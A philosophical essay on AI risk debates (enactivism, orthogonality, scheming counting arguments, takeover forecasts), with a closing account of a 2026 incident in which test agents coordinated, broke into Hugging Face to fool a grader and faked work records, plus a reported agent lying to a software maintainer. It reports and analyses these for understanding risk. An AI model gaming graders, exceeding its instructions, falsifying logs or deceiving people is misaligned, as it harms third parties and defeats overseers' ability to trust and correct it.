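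*The Metaphysics We Train*, which applies Heidegger to deep learning, draws the usual conclusion that AI can't care, because a model can't die and so has nothing at stake. Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards to keep their sum finite, and this doesn't give the agent a limited life. People therefore have to supply the purpose and bear the risk, while the machine does the calculation. *The Metaphysics We Train* infers that the alignment problem, getting AI to pursue what people want, is a pseudo-problem, and that we should treat AI as an instrument and calibrate it to serve the person responsible for using it.

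### A thermostat, a bacterium, a missile and an agent

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It keeps the room at 20 degrees despite open windows and cold nights, but it doesn't rebuild its own parts, and a room at 10 degrees is no worse for the thermostat than one at 20. The claim that a machine's goals are really ours fits this case, because the 20-degree target belongs to the person who set it.

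The bacterium is the enactivists' best example. It swims towards higher concentrations of sugar, and Di Paolo and Thompson report that how it does so often depends on whether it is short of food, contrary to what researchers assumed for decades. Some species aren't attracted to chemicals that resemble their food but that they can't digest, even though those chemicals trigger their sensors. So what a chemical does for the cell affects how the cell swims. A species whose swimming didn't depend on its internal state would seem much more like a thermostat.

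A heat-seeking missile steers towards a jet's engine and corrects its course when the jet turns. It can't be acting to preserve itself, since it works by exploding. Nothing is at stake for the missile, so on the enactive account it has no purpose, but it is still a danger to the pilot.

The fourth case is a language-model agent that a user has told to make a program pass its tests. The task comes from the user, and nothing in the model decays if the agent fails. A cell that stops working soon falls apart, whereas a model's weights can sit unchanged on a disk for years. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses is its own. They grant that reinforcement learning builds in self-evaluation, since an agent learns whether its actions worked out well over time, but the standard still comes from the designer's reward function.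 They conclude that no AI system yet has autonomy in the full enactive sense.

It is less clear that the agent's goals are *ours*. The instruction is borrowed from the user, but training can also produce tendencies that neither the user nor the developer wants, such as o3's tendency to please a grader even when that meant breaking its word. A defender of claim 5 can reply that we only ascribe this aim to the model to describe its behaviour, and that nothing matters to the model itself. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the reassuring part of the original conclusion. We might expect to be able to take back a goal the model borrowed from us, but we could ascribe a goal to almost any behaviour, including behaviour we are trying to stop.

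Having purposes of one's own is therefore different from reliably bringing about an outcome despite obstacles. By the enactive standard, a beetle stuck on its back has a purpose it can't achieve, and the missile usually reaches its target without having a purpose. Claim 5 is only about purposes. To extend it to outcomes, an enactivist would have to show that systems with nothing at stake stop trying sooner or cope worse with surprises. That would be an empirical claim, and it looks doubtful now that agents with no needs can keep working through the obstacles in a week-long programming task.

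Claim 5 does weaken one reason to expect trouble. An organism tends to protect itself because its whole organisation depends on doing so. A machine without needs would protect itself only if it had learned the habit or had worked out that survival served some other goal. Instrumental convergence describes the second case.

### Any intelligence with any goal

Risk theorists generally use "goal" in the sense that applies to the missile. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Bostrom made no assumption about whether such a machine would have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something.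 He believed it could, but thought the matter irrelevant to his concerns. If "goal" means the outcome a system steers towards, Claim 5 could be true without affecting his thesis.

The thesis is also quite weak. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers defend the claim that intelligence and bad goals *could* go together, then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair. If developers could choose goals easily and chose well, the thesis would still be true, but it would give no reason to expect hostile AI. It rules out only the reassuring idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good.

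Müller and Cannon try to restore some of that comfort. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more, including thinking about ethics. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the premises.

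Müller and Cannon's best illustration is a greatly improved program for the board game Go. Real Go programs play better than any human but threaten nobody, because they evaluate nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, the program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if it killed everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of such thoughts couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing against a child can see that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and may let the child win. They find it arbitrary to assume that the program could reason about being turned off but not about whether winning matters most.

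### Would it change its mind?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But to decide whether another goal is better, it needs a standard, and until it has changed its goal, the standard is the goal it already has. If $U$ is the number of paperclips, a paperclip maximiser will switch to protecting ecosystems only if

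$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{switch}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{keep}\,].$$

The same $U$ appears on both sides. A machine that no longer wants paperclips will usually make fewer of them, so the paperclip maximiser will usually keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts conservation as its goal, and promise it $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

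He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. The Go program can consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, all else being equal, and a more intelligent program should be less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the program can agree that the claim is true without changing what it does.

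Häggström thinks this reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He admits that his reply is somewhat circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the probability of the first condition at about 85 per cent. Even if the other two were just as likely and all three were independent, the probability that all three hold would be only about 61 per cent. The moral truth might also be unwelcome, since Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that humanity's extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position.

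Häggström's reply succeeds for the machine he describes, which judges everything by one fixed utility function. Researchers haven't shown that trained systems are like that. A language model's aims could be mixed and changeable enough for reflection to alter them, as Müller and Cannon expect. But their argument also requires the change to be good for us, and they give no reason why it would be.

The behaviour of o3 raises a difficulty for Müller and Cannon. They claim that risk theorists assume the Go program can't have certain thoughts, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Language models can easily produce that thought, but the late version of o3 still usually broke its promise when it expected the grader to reward that. Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that o3 is not superintelligent. They would then have to explain why more intelligence would make the thought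 decisive, when o3 already seems able to think it.

Philosophers in the Heideggerian tradition contradict Müller and Cannon's argument that machines will think better of their goals. *The Metaphysics We Train* argues that a machine without care can never step back and ask whether it should be pursuing its objective. Its example is a medical system that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients, exactly as its objective requires. If this view is right, no increase in a machine's intelligence would lead it to abandon a harmful goal, which is the danger Bostrom warns about in his thesis. The essay can't use the same lack of care to dismiss alignment as a pseudo-problem, because calibrating the medical system so that it reliably serves people is the alignment problem, whether we call the system a mind or an instrument.

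### Machines with needs

In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon also proposes using enactivism to make AI safer. The paper starts from stories like that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. An AI told to solve climate change might similarly do it by getting rid of people. The usual remedy is to specify the objective better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a more sophisticated proposal, in which the machine is unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour, but even this machine has a carefully defined objective.

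Cannon would rather have AI find relevant what people find relevant. He argues that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on what kind of being it is. Similar beings will therefore have similar values, so he thinks we should make AI as much like ourselves as possible. It would have a body, live in physical and social surroundings, extend its abilities with tools, and have to maintain itself as a living thing does. He calls this "high bandwidth" alignment and thinks it is compatible with "low bandwidth" alignment, which relies on specifying objectives.

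The proposal addresses the frame problem, since a machine that needed food and clean air would have a reason to notice when a plan put them at risk. But language models have learned a good deal about what is relevant to people without having any needs. It also doesn't follow that a machine similar to us would have values aligned with ours. Two shipwrecked sailors with one bottle of water have the same kind of body and the same need, and both see at once that the bottle matters. Their shared need puts them in conflict, because each wants the water for himself. We want a machine to care whether we get the water, and making it thirsty too wouldn't achieve that.

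Cannon concedes that an AI's similarity to us does not guarantee safety, because human beings are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. He adds that the more an AI resembles us, the more it may lose the advantages of a tireless machine, which are much of the reason for building one. That loss might make the AI safer, because people usually manage to live with others whose strength is close to their own, but it would also give developers a strong incentive to build something else.

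A machine with real needs could cause people more problems than one without them. In Russell's example, a robot resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. That robot has a reason to stay on only while there is coffee to fetch. A robot that had to maintain itself would have a reason to stay on whatever its task, and would need electricity and spare parts that people might want for other things. If it could also suffer, we might owe it some of those resources. Cannon's design would deliberately build in the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom feared would arise as a side effect.

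Others have suggested moving in the same direction. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) argued that a better grasp of finitude could make AI models more responsible, and that with enough time we might make computers give a damn. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance for an artificial agent would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. The choice would matter a great deal for safety, because an agent that worked to preserve what it had learned would have a reason of its own to resist retraining, one of the main ways developers correct a model's behaviour.

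## Whether the record weakens or strengthens the risk arguments

No AI system has to keep itself alive yet. If one becomes dangerous in the next few years, the danger will come from what it can do and what its training has led it to do. Some people find the record of trained systems reassuring because these systems look so unlike the machine in the classic warnings, while others find it worrying.

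### A machine built like Shakey

Omohundro, Hubinger's team and Carlsmith all describe a system that models the world, compares options and serves an objective. The symbolic AI robot Shakey did all three, but symbolic AI never reached general intelligence. A sceptic can find this reassuring and conclude that the feared system is based on a failed theory of mind, and that the networks people train today won't become such a system.

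The resemblance is real for those three arguments, though the power-seeking theorems and the argument from behaviour alone don't require Shakey's parts. But the word "failed" is misleading, because Cyc's history shows that programmers couldn't write down enough knowledge by hand, not that capable systems work without a model or a planner. Researchers have since found a street map in a network trained on taxi journeys, and plans in an agent that pushes boxes, although nobody programmed them in.

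The evidence for a utility function is weaker. Nobody has found a trained network that uses a single scale to rank all outcomes, and the consistent preferences in language models' answers don't establish that such a scale exists. The sceptic's objection therefore considerably weakens Omohundro's 2008 argument, but it weakens Carlsmith's much less, because Carlsmith's doesn't require a utility function.

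### Whether a network has anywhere to keep a goal

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a more precise objection. It targets an argument from Carlsmith's 2023 report about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. According to the argument, a model that honestly does what training rewards needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

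Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of complete answer sheets that agree with all 992 examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

Someone who picked one of these at random would get a new sum right about once in 19,999 tries. Counting therefore predicts a network that has memorised its examples without learning to add, yet the network learned to answer sums it had never seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. Some of these had weights quite close to those of a network that got 98.5 per cent of new cases right, but ordinary training doesn't produce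 networks like them.

The Dreyfus brothers raised the same puzzle about the mug and the flowerpot. Once a learner favours some categories over others, knowing how many there are does little to help us predict which one it will learn. Belrose and Pope are right that this undermines arguments based only on the number of possible goals.

Readers of the essay made two replies. Some wanted to weight each goal by how simple it is for a network to learn. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends entirely on the weights, which nobody knows well. The other, stronger reply is that good results on new examples are evidence against memorising but not against scheming. A network that has only memorised sums fails on the first new one, whereas a schemer would give the right answers in every test, because that is how it would get through training.

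Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a particular place where it stores a goal. Carlsmith had noted that some discussions of scheming assume a "goal-achieving engine" with a separate "goal slot", so that the whole engine would pursue any new goal put in the slot. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many habits, each triggered by certain contexts, and that people describe the resulting pattern as a goal. An engine ready for any goal would need a great deal of knowledge that its present goal doesn't require, so they expect training to produce something more specialised.

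They add that even a real inner objective might not describe what a system does. Suppose a hospital's software asks a language model for $N$ treatment plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Raising $N$ would produce plans that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. It wouldn't produce a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, since nothing in the records of past lawsuits would make such a plan look especially safe. This is a good argument that a stored objective doesn't automatically make a system cunning, but the patients would still not get their operations.

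The evidence on goal slots is mixed. The mouse that looked for cheese had something like a slot, but it was scattered and the researchers could only partly control it. Belrose and Pope would find o3 harder to explain. Its behaviour followed whatever it believed the grader rewarded, so something in o3 worked rather like a slot for the grader's criteria. Developers have also deliberately built a slot, the prompt. A language-model agent is a general system whose task the user types in, and customers pay for this flexibility, which Belrose and Pope thought training would avoid because it was too inefficient.

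A network may well lack a single place for its *standing* aims, the ones that determine how it treats whatever task it receives. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That is far too confident, because refuting a bad argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it.

### An argument that general AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that machines will ever be capable enough to worry about. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in August 2022, they argue roughly that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body together, and that engineers could match it only by emulating that system. They think this is impossible because the system keeps changing and depends on its surroundings, so no mathematical model that runs on a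 computer can predict its behaviour well enough.

The premise about complex systems may well be true, since nobody can compute what a particular person will do next week. The premise about emulation is weak. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without emulating him, and language models learned from people's writing without being given a model of the writers. One chapter of the book argues that machines will not master human language, and ChatGPT appeared about three months after the book was published. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that ChatGPT doesn't use language as people do, but then their conclusion gives little reassurance about the risk, because Carlsmith's first premise is about outperforming people at tasks that confer power, and a machine could do that without resembling a person.

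The critics' point about complexity weakens risk arguments that depend on a machine planning everything ahead. Economies and governments are complex systems, so no machine could calculate every step of a takeover in advance. But a machine could still succeed by improvising, as generals do in war, if it predicted events somewhat better than its opponents and corrected its mistakes faster.

### How the critics' insights add to the worry

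The critics got several things right, and some of these make the danger harder to manage.

Shakey's engineers could have prevented it from knowing about a room by leaving that room out of its world model. Developers of a general agent can't count on being able to leave things out this way. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals has a world model in its policy, whether or not anyone decided to build one in. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model covers people or off-switches, but an agent that spends a week on software would do better if it learned about permissions, tests and whoever checks the results.

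Shakey's engineers could correct a wrong goal by printing the formula and typing a new one. If Belrose and Pope are right that a network's aims are a pattern across many habits, nobody can read or set those aims directly. Developers have to change the training, watch what the system does, and hope they have watched it in the situations where a wrong goal would show. Goal reductionism makes one story about scheming less likely, but it also removes the most straightforward way to check for wrong goals.

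The Dreyfus brothers' worry that a network may learn a category nobody intended is the most serious of these, because the usual remedy, more varied training, can fail. It worked for the agent that ran past the coin because the reward still came from the coin. But suppose an agent attempts 10,000 programming tasks. In 9,990 of them, the grader passes only finished work. The other ten are impossible, but the grader can be fooled into passing them. Trying to finish the task and trying to get the grader to pass it earn the same reward in the first 9,990 tasks, while only the second earns anything in the other ten. Since the only tasks that distinguish the two aims reward the wrong one, training on more tasks like them would strengthen it.

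Belrose and Pope's point about addition fits this. The network learned to add because it was trained on correct answers. Their optimism about how networks generalise is reasonable only where the reward measures what people want.

### Harm without a classical agent

David Chapman, who wrote Pengi with Agre, doubted that activity requires plans but still takes the danger from AI seriously. In *Better without AI* (2023), he argues that we should worry about the power AI gives or acquires, and much less about whether it will have a mind. His main present-day example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. He thinks it damages politics and people's ability to make sense of events, although hardly anybody thinks it has a mind.

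Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, explains how such harm can come about. We recognise agents largely by their bodies, their ability to move by themselves and their persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling dog, for example, notices it and changes her route. But much of what makes an agent hard to deal with is its ability to learn, adapt and pursue an outcome effectively, which we can't see. A system that recommends videos has plenty of this ability but few of the features by which we recognise agents, so people aren't wary of it.

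Crook calls a system adversarial towards someone if it behaves *as if* maximising a measure that depends on that person acting against their own considered goals. Roughly, an action $x$ goes against a goal $y$ if

$$P(y \mid x) < P(y \mid x'),$$

where $x'$ is some reasonable alternative. Suppose a student wants to be asleep by eleven. If she opens a video app at ten, her chance of managing it is 50 per cent, and if she opens a book it is 80 per cent. Opening the app therefore goes against her goal, and a system trained to maximise viewing time gains from it. Nothing in the system has to stand for her bedtime.

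The example shows that a system can do real harm without representing the goals it undermines. But Crook's recommender is closer to a classical agent than the "as if" suggests, since it learns a good deal about its users and some versions evaluate sequences of recommendations. A recommender also does nothing to stop its owners from switching it off. If they keep it running, they do so because it makes money. The problem then lies with companies and laws, and it could be very serious, but it is different from the danger of a system that people can't stop.

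A capable AI system with no long-term aims could still be a terrible weapon for a malicious person who supplied the aims and did the planning. None of the critics' claims about plans, goals or bodies makes this kind of catastrophe less likely.

### What a failed forecast counts against

Both sides in this debate enjoy quoting the other's bad predictions. Whether a failed forecast should lower our confidence in the view behind it depends on how closely the two were connected. If $S$ is a view about how intelligence works, and a forecast made by its supporters fails, then

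$$P(S \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(\text{fail} \mid S)\,P(S) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}.$$

Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident in $S$, and that the failure had a 50 per cent chance of happening if $S$ is false. If the failure had only a 5 per cent chance when $S$ is true, our confidence in $S$ should drop to about 9 per cent. If it had a 40 per cent chance when $S$ is true, our confidence should drop only to about 44 per cent.

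Dreyfus called the odds overwhelming that a network without a body would look hopelessly stupid. This prediction followed closely from his account of learning, so its failure should count almost fully against that account. It shouldn't count against his claim that nobody can write down common sense as rules, because networks that weren't given any rules were no less likely to succeed if that claim was true. His claim that experts act without consulting a plan is about people, so a failed forecast about machines is only weak evidence against it. Brooks said he had no hope that representations would arise in networks by themselves. That was itself a claim about structure, so its failure counts against him directly. Agre mainly said that plans are one resource among many, so the record counts little against him.

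Risk theorists should face the same test. In many of their best-known stories, a programmer writes down an objective but leaves something out, and the machine follows it to the letter. The theorists assumed that people would have to put human values into code, and Dreyfus had said much the same about common sense. Nobody managed to write down either one, but networks learned much of both from text. A theorist who expected powerful machines to misunderstand ordinary requests, as the god misunderstood Midas, should lose as much credibility as Dreyfus does for expecting them to miss the obvious.

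That discount doesn't apply to every warning. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a machine might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue its own goal. Hubinger's team predicted in 2019 that agents might learn an aim different from the one they were trained to pursue. In 2022 agents did, though in games that researchers had set up to reveal it.

Judging both sides by the same rule can still give uneven results. The critics mostly underestimated what machines would do, while the risk theorists were mostly wrong about what the machines would look like inside. The central premises of the risk arguments concern capability and behaviour, so the theorists' mistakes weaken those arguments much less than the critics' mistakes weaken the argument that AI is safe because it will never manage some task.

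### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test that shows how far these readings differ in practice. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each agent had to break into a practice program by exploiting one specified weakness, and its instructions ruled out other methods. The designers didn't intend the task to be impossible, but it was for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

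METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to leave one another messages through a shared store of software packages. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its internal systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating these events.

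METR found that most of the agents mainly hoped to find out at Hugging Face how their work would be graded, so that they could fool the grader. The technology site The Decoder, reporting OpenAI's first account, had given the motive as stealing solutions to the test. But these agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. They had read a paper about the test and inferred from it that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and got full marks.

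This mistake is a problem for anyone who thinks the agents were only responding to their surroundings. Hundreds of agents organised days of work around a check that didn't exist. They couldn't have been responding to it directly, so something had to represent it. A critic might locate that representation in the messages, where agents repeatedly described the imaginary grader to one another, and not in the networks. That may be partly right, but the agents were still using a representation.

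There is also good evidence of planning. One agent weighed including a risky trick in its submission, estimated in writing that the trick had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and more than a 10 per cent chance of ruining its task, and removed it minutes before submitting. Another agent took charge of a large part of the group's work, chose three general approaches to deceiving the grader, and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agre and Chapman wrote that a plan is more like a message than a program. This agent's plans were sent as messages, and each recipient had to work out what its assignment meant.

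Many of the agents sought means that would be useful for a range of goals, as risk theorists would expect. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, METR's software classified 66 as having a general interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, beyond any specific use for them. But unlike Omohundro's self-protecting machine, many agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget believed the grader had already disqualified it, and reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", which made the sacrifice rational.

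In the theory of instrumental convergence, survival is only a means to an agent's goals, so an agent that gives it up doesn't contradict the theory. It is harder to explain why an agent that expected to get nothing would care how other agents scored, since an agent maximising its own score wouldn't. A habit of cooperating would explain this better, and one researcher told METR's team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

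Much else in the record fits Belrose and Pope's picture of habits triggered by context. Agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help, and hoped only to find something interesting to share. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in quickly. One of them noted that the attack was outside its instructions, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

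Apart from the agents' aims, the attack probably depended on all three of these conditions: impossible tasks, thousands of copies running at once, and a store where they could leave notes. In this respect it resembles the industrial accidents that the "hot mess" researchers expected. It unfolded differently, because the agents looked for ways round blocked access, which faulty equipment doesn't do.

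Researchers could separate some of these readings by telling a new group of agents, truthfully, that the grader checks only the final answer. Agents that wanted a passing score would submit and stop, while agents acting from a habit of exploring and helping might carry on. METR couldn't try this on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The record contains one clue, but it is weak. A leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful about the test, but its run ended soon afterwards.

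The agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds, but they only occasionally showed the moral restraint that Thorstad thought possible. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher under false pretences, and the group dropped the idea. But in roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

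This was not clearly scheming, either. About 7 per cent of the agents faked parts of the record of their actions, and in the cases METR examined the faking was meant to deceive the automatic grader. The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some noted that their credentials no longer worked and waited. The events of July therefore don't refute Belrose and Pope's forecast about scheming, though their claim that training is strongly biased towards what people want looks much weaker.

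All of this depends on evidence with known weaknesses. METR had to use AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it found their judgement unreliable. These agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The reasons an agent writes down may omit some of what influenced its actions. METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, which is what we would most need to know to tell whether it came from a learned aim or a set of habits.

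The choice between them made no practical difference to Hugging Face. As a group, the agents kept working towards an outcome, trying new routes when old ones failed, against the interests of people who had never agreed to take part. This supports the risk arguments that rest on behaviour, but gives much less support to those that require each system to have a fixed, long-term goal of its own.

### Christiano's warning

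Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals make the important decisions on Earth, and nobody who wants to stop them can.

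He also put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview the same month, he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be an AI *able* to overthrow a government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures imply a roughly 30% chance that the system would take over if it existed. None of these numbers comes from a calculation that others could check.

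*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that training gives AI an incentive to get a high score, which is different from an incentive to help people, and that systems are learning to exploit the difference. This is the problem of the ten impossible tasks. It requires a system that can work out what its grader rewards and find ways to get it. The experiments on o3 are evidence of the first ability, and the break-in is evidence of the second. No one in Christiano's account designs a utility function, and the problem doesn't require a goal stored in one place, a single ranking of all outcomes, a body or anything at stake for the machine. None of the critics' five claims, even if true, would refute his concern.

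The weak point in the argument from behaviour alone is whether a system that overcomes other obstacles will also work round people. One of Christiano's examples bears on this. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in the year, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to get harmful code into a public software project and, he said, "ran into humans as an obstacle". It lied to the project's maintainer and invented a second user to put pressure on him. In this case a trained system treated human resistance as another obstacle to get past, though we can't tell from one test how common this is.

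*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another of the lectures that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. One reason Belrose and Pope gave against scheming was that networks tend to respond smoothly, so a subtle sign that nobody is watching shouldn't change their behaviour much. If Christiano is right, networks can learn to respond to such signs. Watching behaviour, the main check available when nobody can read a network's goals, would also become less reliable as systems improve.

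The weakest step in the risk arguments is still the one from gaming a score to taking over the world. An agent that cares only about its current task has no obvious reason to take over a government. Christiano's defenders can reply that people who could correct a score, or retrain the system that earned it, are obstacles to what the system seeks, and the July agents did spend days trying to interfere with their own grading. A sceptic can point out that those agents wanted very little beyond that, and that many gave up their own runs.

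The short runs are only limited reassurance. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer built on them. The project continued after the first agent's run ended, though neither agent needed an aim that extended beyond its own run. People who argue that AI could take over usually assume that a single system keeps the same goal for years. A series of short-lived agents that read one another's notes could perhaps take over without such a lasting goal, although nobody has seen such a series pursue anything as ambitious as control over people.

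Christiano's record should be judged like everyone else's. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. By September 2026 he saw a meaningful risk of losing control very soon. He changed his mind in response to events, so he isn't repeating an old prediction. But he misjudged the pace once and may misjudge it again, in either direction.

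His diagnosis also changes the remedy, because a danger that comes from reward calls for graders that can't be fooled rather than a better utility function. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the rest of the solution. People would then have to judge whether that solution works or only looks good to its graders.
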